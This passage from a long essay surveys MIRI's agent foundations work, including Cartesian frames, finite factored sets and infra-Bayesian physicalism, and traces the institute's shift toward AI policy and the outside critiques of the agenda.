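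So where an agent ends depends on the frame, and the theory gives exact relations between the different answers without favouring any of them. Swapping the rows and columns of any frame gives another valid frame, in which the weather chooses and the driver is its environment. Each frame also assumes that the agent can freely choose any of its options, which causes trouble when an agent can reason about its own program.

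### Finite factored sets

A table of options and states is one way to write a set of worlds as a product. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) studies such products in general. A factorization of a set is a collection of factors, each a way of sorting the set's members into groups, such that choosing one group from each factor picks out exactly one member.

Garrabrant's example, adapted from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, is a symbol that is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green. Someone could also classify the four possibilities as "bleen" or "grue".

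| | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | bleen | grue |
| Green | grue | bleen |

Any two of colour, number and bleen-or-grue form a factorization, since knowing both identifies the symbol. The only other factorization has a single factor that distinguishes all four symbols.

The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. If the factors are colour and number, the history of colour is just colour, but the history of bleen-or-grue contains both. One variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's, so here colour comes before bleen-or-grue. Two variables are "orthogonal" if their histories share no factor. Garrabrant proved that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in every probability distribution on the factored set, and that the same holds for conditional orthogonality and conditional independence.

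Data can therefore help show which variables are basic. Suppose 80% of symbols are blue, 70% are 0, and colour and number are independent. Then 62% are bleen. If colour and bleen-or-grue were independent too, 0.8 × 0.62, or about 50%, of symbols would be both blue and bleen. The actual figure is 56%, which suggests that colour and number are the basic variables. Judea Pearl's method for inferring causes requires someone to supply the variables first.

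Garrabrant noted that a factored set with two factors is essentially a Cartesian frame, except that it leaves out which factor is the agent. The theory says more about what it means for an agent to observe something. An agent observes an event, in his sense, if two conditions hold:

- Its choice is orthogonal to whether the event happens.
- If the event doesn't happen, its choice is orthogonal to everything it cares about.

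In counterfactual mugging, the agent that sees heads doesn't observe heads in this sense, because its willingness to pay affects what it receives on tails. It therefore can't safely ignore the possibility of tails.

Garrabrant hoped to use the theory to infer from a logical inductor's probabilities which logical facts depend on which others, but it isn't ready for this. If all four symbols are equally likely, the three variables are pairwise independent, which the theory has no reasonable way to represent. He expected such cases to be common in logical induction. Most of his results also require finite sets, and he didn't know whether a program can always decide if a given ordering in time follows from a set of independence facts.

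### Answers to the four questions

Cartesian frames and finite factored sets describe structure but don't supply a prior or a learning rule, so they can't be theories of induction by themselves. Infra-Bayesian physicalism addresses all four questions that Soares and Fallenstein asked, with uneven success.

| Question | Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Cartesian frames and finite factored sets |
|---|---|---|
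| What is the induction problem? | Learning about physics and computations together, from inside the world | None stated |
| Which worlds contain the agent? | Those that run its source code | Any world that someone chooses to divide that way |
| What is a simplicity prior over them? | Short descriptions of physics, with no bridge rule, but no exact definition | None |
| How is the agent scored? | By its losses over computations, with no guarantees about learning | No score |

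The second answer is the theory's main advance. Reflective oracles let an agent consider worlds that contain it, but the bridge transform also provides a test for finding the agent in a physical description that doesn't mention it. The test finds only runs of an exact program, and how much computation it takes is unknown, which matters for any agent with limited computing power.

For scoring, Kosoy and Appel define an agent's "physicalist intelligence" as

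g = −log Pr[L(π) ≤ L(G)],

where L is the worst expected loss, G is the agent, and π is a policy drawn at random from some baseline. With logarithms to base 2, the agent scores 10 if only one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well. Soares had asked what score still makes sense when the world can alter the agent's memory. This one doesn't answer him, because Ogren says that formal guarantees for physicalist agents would need assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory.

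### What other people have done with the theories

Most outside engagement with infra-Bayesian physicalism has been to explain it. The podcast AXRP interviewed Kosoy about infra-Bayesianism in 2021 and about the physicalist theory in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). One reader of the original post asked for a symbol-free explanation of monotonicity and said it would take a year to get used to the notation. Another asked what the set of physical states adds, since it drops out before the agent calculates its loss. Kosoy conceded that the theory might work without it, and the 2025 version defines hypotheses directly in terms of computations.

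That version isn't an independent test, because Ogren credits all the mathematics to Kosoy, who is his wife. He argues that the theory probably captures something deep, because it was designed to stop agents from giving their own observations a special status and turned out to help with several other problems. This would be stronger evidence if those solutions came with learning guarantees.

The underlying approach to uncertainty has attracted more outside work. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal et al., 2026), a workshop paper with 15 authors, reports a worst-case advantage for infra-Bayesian agents. One would hope for this result, since these agents choose by the worst case, and it doesn't test the bridge transform.

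*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) extends the two-dimensional table of Cartesian frames to have one dimension per agent. It also defines what each agent can ensure or prevent, including when the others behave in particular ways. As in the original theory, the division into agents is an input.

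## How MIRI moved away from the research, 2016 to 2026

MIRI withdrew from agent foundations gradually. In 2016 it split its time between the 2014 agenda and a second one, and from 2017 its main focus was a third programme. MIRI was still funding agent foundations when Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames in 2020, but its leaders had been more excited about other research for three years. It closed the agent foundations team in 2024.

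### The machine-learning agenda of 2016

The first change came in May 2016, a few months before MIRI announced logical induction. MIRI assigned half of its team, Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, to a new machine learning agenda for at least a year (MIRI, 2016).

In the agenda, Taylor, Yudkowsky, LaVictoire and Critch (2016) asked how to give a learning system the right objective, and how to keep it from doing harm when the objective is slightly wrong. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) lists eight problems, three about systems that leave more decisions to people and five about systems that act on their own. In one example, a cooking robot finds the fridge nearly empty and has to decide whether to cook the cat. The robot could detect that it is unsure whether cats are food and ask someone, or its designers could give it a concept of food cautious enough to exclude cats.

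MIRI meant the new agenda mainly for a future in which advanced AI arrives fairly soon and grows out of existing machine learning. The 2014 agenda assumed little about when or how advanced AI would arrive. To make the difference clearer, MIRI changed the older report's title from *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* to one beginning with "Agent Foundations". Of the three problems, only naturalized induction closely resembled a problem on the new list, because both agendas needed systems that represent the world itself and not just their own sensor readings.

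Vingean reflection became a lower priority at the same time. In MIRI's August strategy update (MIRI, 2016), Soares doubted that much easy progress was left without further advances in logical uncertainty or decision theory. MIRI had learned a lot about implementation from Fallenstein and Kumar's work with the proof assistant HOL. But Soares had seen no major theoretical breakthrough in the area since late 2012, when Fallenstein developed model polymorphism, a relative of parametric polymorphism.

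The machine-learning agenda, MIRI's first alternative to agent foundations, soon lost its leader. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced that Taylor and LaVictoire had left. According to MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018), the researchers on the agenda moved on to other projects on good terms, and MIRI had found the agenda's problems "less obviously tractable" than those of its other agendas.

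The researchers who joined as Taylor and LaVictoire left were mostly known for work on the older problems. The newsletter lists Marcello Herreshoff, Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski as new full-time researchers. Herreshoff had co-written the tiling agents draft, and Benson-Tilsen was an author of *Logical Induction*. Eisenstat and Demski later produced and explained the untrollable prior.

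### Shorter timelines

By April 2017 MIRI's senior staff expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, sooner than they had a year or two before. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gives as one reason AlphaGo, a program that had overtaken the best human Go players without, in MIRI's view, any large conceptual advance. The staff still thought there was a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035.

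Shorter AGI timelines favoured research that could produce useful results quickly. MIRI also began to explore some new directions in private, at least until late 2017, because it couldn't rule out that the results would help people build AGI sooner.

In the same update, Soares scored MIRI's progress on each of its problems and forecast the year ahead. Garrabrant took over the forecasts in 2018. A score of 1 means limited progress, 3 modest and 5 sizable. The figures in brackets are MIRI's earlier predictions.

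| Problem | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | Forecast for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5 (3) | 5 (5) | 2 (2) | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 (3) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 3 |

Progress on logical uncertainty and naturalized induction slowed sharply in the year after logical induction appeared. Soares had predicted this, based on how hard he thought further progress would be and how many hours MIRI planned to spend on it.

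MIRI made much more progress on Vingean reflection than it expected, by its own scoring. It predicted limited progress in both 2016 and 2017 and gave itself a 4 both times. It credited most of the progress it had seen by early 2017 to methods built on probability and fixed points, and said this was why it was now working with logical inductors and reflective oracles. This somewhat supports Soares and Fallenstein's view that a theory of logical uncertainty would help with trust between agents. The evidence is weak, though, because MIRI graded its own work and each score reflects only the year's most important results, including some that nobody had written up.

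### Embedded agency and its four headings

During 2017 Garrabrant reorganised the 2014 agenda, and in late 2018 he and Demski explained the new arrangement in their essay *Embedded Agency*. The essay treats the old problems as aspects of a single one. An embedded agent has no sharp boundary with its environment, is smaller than that environment, has to reason about itself, and may have parts that work against one another. The essay has four headings:

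- **Decision theory** is about how such an agent should compare its options when it can't step outside the world to do so.
- **Embedded world-models** is about how it can represent a world larger than itself.
- **Robust delegation** is about how to build a very capable agent that one can trust to act on one's behalf.
- **Subsystem alignment** is about how to keep the parts of a system from pursuing goals of their own.

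MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) shows where each of the older problems went.

| Problem in 2014 | Heading in 2018 | Other problems under that heading |
|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty | Embedded world-models | Models with several levels of detail; what to do when one's basic picture of the world turns out to be wrong |
| Naturalized induction | Embedded world-models | The same |
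| Vingean reflection | Robust delegation | Learning what people value; accepting correction; helping people supervise a system |

Grouping logical uncertainty with naturalized induction made sense, since Soares and Fallenstein had thought the second depended on the first. Vingean reflection, which in 2014 was about a machine trusting its successor, changed more because it now shared a heading with the problem of people having to trust a machine.

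Subsystem alignment had no counterpart in the 2014 list, but it came partly out of work on induction. Taylor, Eisenstat and Garrabrant had been studying how a reasoning procedure like Solomonoff induction might produce subagents with their own goals. They were also looking for other induction methods that might avoid this.

MIRI warned that its new headings made its forecasts look more accurate than they had been. In 2016 it had made more progress than it expected on Vingean reflection and less than it expected on two other problems. The new headings grouped all three under robust delegation, where these errors partly cancel out.

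### An engineering programme

MIRI explained its third line of research in November 2018. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) traced it to ideas from Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and himself, the latter two of whom had written the 2014 agenda. Its most ambitious aim was to find a new foundation for optimisation that people could understand and direct from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks by making many small adjustments that reduce their errors. The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic, and built software to test their intuitions.

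Soares saw this as a new approach to the same kind of problem. He called the common goal "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity. Even the best mathematicians of 1700 couldn't discuss it coherently, but a student can now learn about it from textbooks. He thought anyone who wasn't excited by logical inductors probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. He wrote that agent foundations remained a major focus alongside the new work.

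Soares wrote that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with an unusual kind of mathematician, whereas good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the newer programme. In December 2017, MIRI (2017) had set a goal of hiring around ten research staff over two years, most of them software engineers, so most of the planned growth was in the newer programme. MIRI had added two by its 2018 fundraiser. In its review of that year, it counted three, including the well-known Haskell developer Edward Kmett, and expected six to eight by the end of 2019.

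### Research that stayed private

In the same 2018 update, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. He called this policy "nondisclosed-by-default".

One reason was that a good theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic, which tracks the largest possible rounding error in a calculation, makes results more trustworthy but doesn't make computers faster, so there would be no reason to hide a safety theory like it. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares found it hard to tell in advance which of the two MIRI's results would resemble.

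Researchers had also told MIRI that they held back from some ideas because they hadn't yet thought through the possible dangers, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group.

Soares believed outsiders would lose little. He compared MIRI's research to Michael Faraday's notebooks on electricity and magnetism, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations. Machine-learning researchers weren't using logical induction, and he didn't think they were supposed to. He was excited by it because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical facts.

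But he expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, get useful criticism from people elsewhere, and convince donors that the work deserved support. The policy would also limit collaboration with the few outsiders who cared about the same problems.

The policy makes it hard to judge how much MIRI achieved on the three problems after 2017. MIRI continued to publish some agent foundations work, but it also kept most of its research outside the engineering programme private, and it said its public work was not representative of the whole.

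Soares wrote in 2018 that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem while working on the new programme. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", but said he wasn't putting much time into writing papers. In its fundraising post that year, MIRI called several of its recent public results in agent foundations "relatively small" compared with this one. MIRI didn't list the paper among its research in its 2020 strategy update. Without a published proof, others can't check the claim or build on it.

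### What had "largely failed" in 2020

In December 2020 Soares reported in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that MIRI's search for practical foundations for AI that didn't depend on gradient descent had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) likewise announced cuts only to the research directions described in 2018.

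The verdict did not apply to agent foundations, which MIRI had continued to support in parallel. In the same update, MIRI named Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism as its most interesting public work of the year. Demski listed four pieces of his own, including an essay on how logical induction should change the way people think about updating their beliefs.

Soares didn't know why the newer programme had failed. The cause could have been poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. A flaw in the theory might have affected agent foundations too, because Soares had described the two programmes as "quite contiguous". But he identified no such flaw, and he and many of his colleagues still had some hope in the theory. He thought it better to give up and look for something else because progress was too slow given how soon he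 expected AGI.

Some of the programme's staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the programme, and others turned to different experiments. MIRI's leaders began looking for a new plan. They were pessimistic about most alignment research elsewhere, so they had no obvious programme to join.

### Money and staff

MIRI's income and spending grew quickly while its leaders were moving away from the 2014 agenda. Its largest regular supporter was Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation.

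| Year | MIRI's spending | Money raised | From Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1.73 million | $2.29 million | $500,000 |
| 2017 | just under $2.1 million | $5.85 million | $1.25 million |
| 2020 | slightly above $7.4 million (December estimate) | about $6.4 million by December | $4.38 million |

The $1.25 million in 2017 was the first instalment of a three-year grant, which Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) records as $3,750,000 in total. Cryptocurrency gifts made up about 42% of what MIRI raised in 2017, including $1.01 million from an anonymous donor and $764,970 from Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum. In 2018 MIRI received $1.02 million from a second anonymous Ethereum investor (MIRI, 2018), and the departing administrator of the Long-Term Future Fund recommended a grant of $489,000.

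MIRI's income in 2020 included $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supported some of the agent foundations researchers after they left. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, puts Open Philanthropy's whole award of April 2020 at $7,703,750, or about 60% of MIRI's expected budgets for 2020 and 2021. It also gives MIRI's 2021 revenue as $25.6 million, citing ProPublica.

MIRI's spending more than quadrupled between 2016 and 2020, and at the end of 2020 MIRI felt secure enough to skip its usual winter fundraiser. None of these figures separates agent foundations from the rest of its work.

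MIRI's budget grew, but its agent foundations team stayed the same size, according to a footnote in its next strategy update, which covers 2021 and 2022. The footnote adds that "we didn't put any effort into trying to expand the team". In those two years MIRI's leaders mainly looked for a better plan, talked to other people in the field and wrote up their views. They also gave smaller-scale support to agent foundations and to what remained of the 2017 programme.

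### The turn to policy

MIRI published that strategy update in January 2024, under its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon. Policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI wanted governments to agree to stop progress toward smarter-than-human AI until scientists understood it much better, and it wanted to explain to the public why this was necessary.

MIRI had become less hopeful about technical work and more hopeful about politics. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of its staff had expected. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers estimated when AGI would arrive, and their median estimate was nine years away. Policymakers and the public had also taken the risk of human extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. Bourgon had attended a US Senate forum that opened with a question about the probability of doomsday.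 He still thought policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to.

According to another footnote, Soares and Yudkowsky held the more radical view that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence. They thought people should first find ways to enhance human minds, and then let the resulting smarter people work on the problem. This is a reason to give up nearly all alignment research, whatever one thinks of the 2014 problems.

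Lisa Thiergart, a staff member who contributed to the post, disagreed. She thought MIRI's advantage in the medium and long term still lay in research. She suggested, among other things, drawing on its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks that regulators could use.

In the update, MIRI still promised to continue alignment research and expand the research team, and its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated that it was supporting various technical programmes. But discussions about the agent foundations team were probably already under way, since Demski later wrote that much of his research time in the first half of 2024 had gone into the process that led to the team's closure.

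### The end of the team

MIRI announced the closure in its *June 2024 Newsletter* on 14 June. Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers.

MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had originally set up and "sponsored" the team. As AI capabilities advanced, the two had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes", and had turned to other priorities. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" as a true attempt at one of the most crucial challenges facing humanity, and did not claim that the problems were badly posed.

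Before deciding, senior leaders considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity handles the money and legal status of a project that runs itself. MIRI already had a similar arrangement with AI Impacts. The leaders decided against both options, for reasons not given in the newsletter. MIRI continued to sponsor some other alignment research, so the decision didn't end all its support for technical work.

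### Where the researchers went

The team had no new institution to move to. Around the time of the announcement, supporters were looking for a fiscal sponsor and advising the researchers on how to form their own organisation. The researchers hadn't agreed on a leader or a common agenda, and some of the supporters thought an umbrella organisation for people with separate projects would suit them better.

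In August, Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. He had applied for grants and looked for work but had no funding yet. For the sake of his sanity, he planned to mostly stop worrying about money and get back to research.

Several former members of the team tried to raise money together through AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network. AFFINE applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on their behalf but received only relatively small amounts. Its organisers were still looking for a workable model, and until then the researchers seemed likely to keep applying for grants individually. Besides losing their salaries, the researchers were no longer colleagues and no longer had someone at MIRI to handle fundraising and administration for them.

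In late 2024, Demski still had no funding for his work on tiling, though he and two co-authors published *Understanding Trust* the next year. Infra-Bayesian research received some support elsewhere. The American branch of ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit, hired Alex Appel, Kosoy's co-author on the physicalist theory, and supported Gergely Szűcs's work on infra-Bayesian approaches to AI safety.

By then much of the new work on the old problems came from ARC, Wyeth and Hutter, and the group at Google. This work did not require a research team at MIRI, but no single institution had taken over MIRI's former responsibility for all three problems.

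### MIRI in 2025 and 2026

At least one MIRI employee still thought well of the agent foundations work in 2025. During that year's fundraiser, someone asked why a donor should choose MIRI over other organisations. The employee, speaking only for themselves, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because it had produced a lot of good research and many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee also said that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had seemed the right bet but had led to essentially nothing.

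By the summer of 2026 MIRI was campaigning for a worldwide halt to the development of the most capable AI systems. Its Technical Governance Team had compared four ways governments might respond to advancing AI, and concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. The team had also drafted a sample treaty to show how a halt could work, and had six new papers accepted for a workshop on technical AI governance.

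Other staff ran a daily news service about AI, published opinion articles and gave interviews. Soares was promoting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superintelligent AI. All the research in MIRI's summer newsletter was about governance.

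## Too hard, badly posed or short of researchers: testing the explanations

Logical induction had few successors, and there are three main explanations. MIRI's leaders came to think that this kind of research would not produce results in time. Outside reviewers doubted that MIRI had picked the right problems or posed them well. Too few people may also have worked on the problems. These explanations are compatible, and the best one may differ from problem to problem.

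### How much work followed

The table covers papers and posts that appeared after *Logical Induction*, mainly concern one of the three problems, and contribute a new definition, theorem, algorithm or experiment. It leaves out surveys, interviews, statements of aims and general work on infra-Bayesian learning, and it counts separate accounts of the same theory once. It lists only the main works, so the totals are minimums.

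| Problem | Works since *Logical Induction* | Number | Without ARC's approach and the Google paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty | Kosoy's incomplete models; Eisenstat's untrollable prior and a sequel; boundedly rational inductive agents; five works by ARC; two by other people on ARC's no-coincidence conjecture | 11 | 4 |
| Vingean reflection | Eisenstat's tiling result; the one-step probabilistic attempt; *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*; *Understanding Trust* and an unsigned sequel; Payor's small tiling result | 6 | 6 |
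| Naturalized induction | Cartesian frames and an extension; finite factored sets; infra-Bayesian physicalism and its non-monotonic version; Self-AIXI; two papers by Wyeth, Hutter and others; the Google paper by Meulemans and colleagues | 9 | 8 |
| Total | | 26 | 18 |

The smaller total, eighteen works in ten years, is the better measure of what grew out of MIRI's agenda, because ARC built its own theory and the Google group was mainly interested in agents that learn alongside one another. That is fewer than two works a year, and Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kosoy wrote or supplied the mathematics for half of them.

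At least eight of the 26 works appeared in 2025, the year after MIRI closed its agent foundations team, so the research continued without MIRI's support. The count can't include results that MIRI kept private, such as Soares's claimed solution to the original tiling problem. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page also lists posts on the subject, but it mixes results with explanatory essays and doesn't sort them by problem.

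### Unsolvable, or not solvable in time

MIRI's leaders have mostly cited a lack of time. MIRI (2024) wrote in April that it had become increasingly pessimistic about humanity solving the alignment problem in time. Two months later it gave a similar reason for closing the agent foundations team.

Several theorems show that something is impossible, but each rules out only one kind of answer, so they don't show that the problems have no solution. Löb's theorem prevents an agent from endorsing everything that a reasoner like itself can prove. Sawin and Demski showed that no program can approximate Hutter's prior. No heuristic estimator can improve its estimate with every valid argument. In each case, researchers weakened the requirement and kept working.

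Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, took the same attitude to Gödel's theorems. He thought the work in the proof assistant HOL showed that useful reflection was possible in practice, though Gödel had shown it was impossible in full generality. He also called the problem of extending probability theory to logical facts "surprisingly tractable".

A problem's difficulty also depends on what counts as solving it. One reviewer suggested that an agent could get around the Löbian obstacle with a long but finite chain of successors, each using weaker axioms than the last. Another suggestion was to build the agent from modules and let it improve some of them as long as they kept certain weak properties. Soares replied that MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found it didn't help. He agreed that finite chains help in a sense, but MIRI had no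 plans to run such agents. It was studying the obstacle to learn why the best models of abstract reasoning fail when they reason about themselves. Someone who only wanted a working system might have accepted the finite chain.

If lack of time is the real obstacle, we should expect people who think AGI will come soon to leave the research even while it is making progress, and people who think it will come later to stay. There is some evidence of both. In 2017, MIRI rated its progress on Vingean reflection well above its own forecast, but moved its main focus elsewhere that same year. Kosoy, who has continued to work on the theory, told Petillo in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* that she doesn't think the timelines are quite as short as many people worried about AI risk believe. But this is only one organisation and one researcher, and both had other reasons for their choices.

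The claim about time also depends on how many people are working. A problem that would take five researchers thirty years might take fifty researchers much less time, though mathematical work is rarely that easy to divide. MIRI was therefore partly forecasting how many researchers there would be, a number it helped to determine.

### The argument over a pause

MIRI's stated objection to agent foundations was lack of time, but the halt in AI development that MIRI wants would give researchers more of it. When MIRI announced in June 2024 that the team was leaving, a commenter asked why it wouldn't at least act as the researchers' fiscal sponsor. The commenter argued that a pause is beneficial because people can use the time. Even if the plan was to pause AI and wait for a generation of children genetically enhanced for intelligence, those children would need as much earlier work as possible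 to build on.

A MIRI employee replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. Its leaders didn't have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, though the employee thought it was good that the research existed. MIRI's main aims were now to make a halt more likely and to improve the world's understanding of the situation. It was open to promising alignment projects that suited it, whether they would be valuable with a pause or without one. Another participant asked which projects those might be, and whether MIRI was setting an especially high bar for alignment research.

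This reply is broader than the reason in the newsletter. Someone can think a theory would be very valuable during a long pause and still not fund it because they think a long pause is unlikely. MIRI did think its policy work was very unlikely to succeed. But the same uncertainty affects the case for campaigning, since a halt is worth less if nobody is ready to use it. Another commenter argued for maximising the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of progress on alignment, which would mean that a year's delay achieves little if nobody does useful research during it.

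Kosoy made much the same point to Petillo. If policy succeeds in delaying dangerous AI, it only provides more time, and she thinks the most important use of that time is to work on theoretical foundations.

Others defended the separation. One commenter had drafted an open letter against it, arguing that the research should be ready in case AI systems could one day speed it up. After talking to the team, the commenter decided that the researchers would be better off in their own organisation, where they could set their agendas and raise money, than in one that had lost hope in their work. Another thought an independent group might find it easier to raise money from people who disagreed with MIRI's politics. These benefits came slowly, because the researchers raised little money together and had no new institution to join.

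### Doubts about the problems themselves

The most thorough outside review took place in 2016, when Open Philanthropy was deciding how much money to give MIRI. MIRI submitted four papers and one unpublished result from the previous 18 months. Four of the five concerned logical uncertainty, and the fifth was Fallenstein and Kumar's work on HOL. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the papers. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, reviewed the unpublished result, logical induction.

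The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The HOL paper was an exception, and they disagreed about a draft by Kosoy. Open Philanthropy compared the total output with what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years.

The advisers generally didn't think that solving these problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its overall judgment on relevance "particularly tentative". Christiano, who had thought about these subjects for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic.

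The poor reviews are weak evidence that MIRI had made little progress. MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they didn't have time for enough discussion. Soares published the forecasts he had made before the reviews. He gave outside reviewers a 20% chance of calling *Inductive Coherence* good and an 8% chance of calling *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* good. But he also gave the HOL paper only a 10% chance of a good outside review, and it was the one that impressed people. He expected no serious technical flaws, but a reviewer found gaps in the main proof of the online learning paper. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications.

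More importantly, the reviewers separately assessed two papers whose value came from combining them. *Inductive Coherence* gave a way to assign probabilities that respect logical relations. For example, if two claims can't both be true, their probabilities add up to at most 1 even before anyone knows which is false. The online learning paper gave a way to learn from patterns. For example, after seeing enough digits of pi, a reasoner should think a distant digit is as likely to be 5 as 3. The simplest methods for doing these two things seemed incompatible. MIRI's attempts to reconcile them led to logical induction, which is much stronger than the method in either paper.

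Open Philanthropy's opinion of the work improved once it had a fuller review of logical induction. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) describes a "very positive" assessment of the result by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety, which was a major reason for the larger second grant. Taken together, its advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical of the value of MIRI's research. It now thought the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, but still did not think this was likely.

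Dewey explained his own doubts in 2017, after spending about 100 hours on the agenda for the first review. He agreed with MIRI that AIXI, Solomonoff induction and causal decision theory were unsatisfactory, mostly for the same reasons. But he couldn't find a case in which anyone had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in that system. AIXI and Solomonoff induction had existed for years without being useful in this way, though two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired them.

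He gave about a 20% chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help people build aligned AI if they had done little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% after taking other research into account. He was more hopeful about training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He thought that if such a system needed a deeper theory, failures in earlier systems would probably reveal that need.

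Soares answered that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used, such as a preference for simple hypotheses and a search through possible futures. He thought Bayesian probability was a better precedent, since machine learning researchers use it to justify and understand their methods, and he expected a theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in the same way. He also thought small early decisions could do lasting damage. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this still causes security flaws.

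### Why MIRI used logic

Some reviewers objected to MIRI's methods as well as its aims. One thought the Löbian obstacle probably wouldn't affect reasoners that use probabilities and judge their own reliability by the same kinds of evidence people use. Soares mostly agreed. He pointed out that people more or less manage to trust themselves, and he wanted a theory that explained how this could work.

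He used logic because mathematicians already had good tools for expressing claims such as "this program outputs 7". He thought practical AI systems would almost certainly not be based on logic, and he was happy to replace these tools with better ones. But he didn't accept that real systems could escape the problem by relying on rules of thumb, because a rule of thumb probably won't work very well if it approximates a method that can't work.

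This defence fits the view that the agenda produces specifications for good reasoning rather than components for a machine. On this view, the important part of logical induction is the criterion that no efficient trader can exploit the reasoner. The slow algorithm matters as proof that the criterion can be met. A neural network might one day meet it too, without containing a market of traders, and people could then prove things about the network's reasoning without understanding its parts.

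The interpretation answers the objection that nobody will build an AI out of logical inductors, but it doesn't show that anyone can tell whether a neural network meets the criterion. Another reviewer had a related worry about *Inductive Coherence*, whose guarantees concern what happens given unlimited time. A system could meet them while being certain of something it hadn't proved, as long as it would correct the mistake with more computation. The reviewer wanted to know whether a particular system was behaving reasonably now.

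As a better model, the reviewer suggested research on Q-learning, a common method of training AI systems by reward. Q-learning systematically overestimates how good situations are. Researchers found a correction, double Q-learning, which also improved the performance of modern systems. Soares agreed that this kind of research was worthwhile, but thought that the machine learning community was already well placed to do it and that MIRI could add more by working on questions that didn't suit established methods. This is a good argument for a small nonprofit choosing unusual problems, but it doesn't answer the reviewer's objection about guarantees in unlimited time, which also applies to logical induction.

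### Whether there is a tidy theory to find

In *Realism about rationality*, Ngo (2018) connected his scepticism about agent foundations to a mindset he considered common in the rationalist community around the forum LessWrong. In this mindset, rationality is something like momentum in physics, which has a simple and exact theory. Ngo thought intelligence might be more like evolutionary fitness, which is a useful concept even though nobody can write down a formula for a particular animal's fitness and the idea of a perfectly fit organism makes little sense. If perfect rationality is like perfect fitness, studying ideal agents is a poor way to understand real ones.

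One good reply is that a theory of rationality could be valuable without being as exact as physics, just as the inexact idea of fitness was important to biology. However, engineers can build on an exact theory in ways they can't with an inexact one, so an inexact theory of rationality might help people understand AI without helping them make it safe. Another good reply is that much of agent foundations tries to make ideal theories less idealised. Logical induction, for example, gave up logical omniscience and produced an algorithm that a computer can run, however slowly. Ngo later changed his mind and now holds a view close to the one he had criticised.

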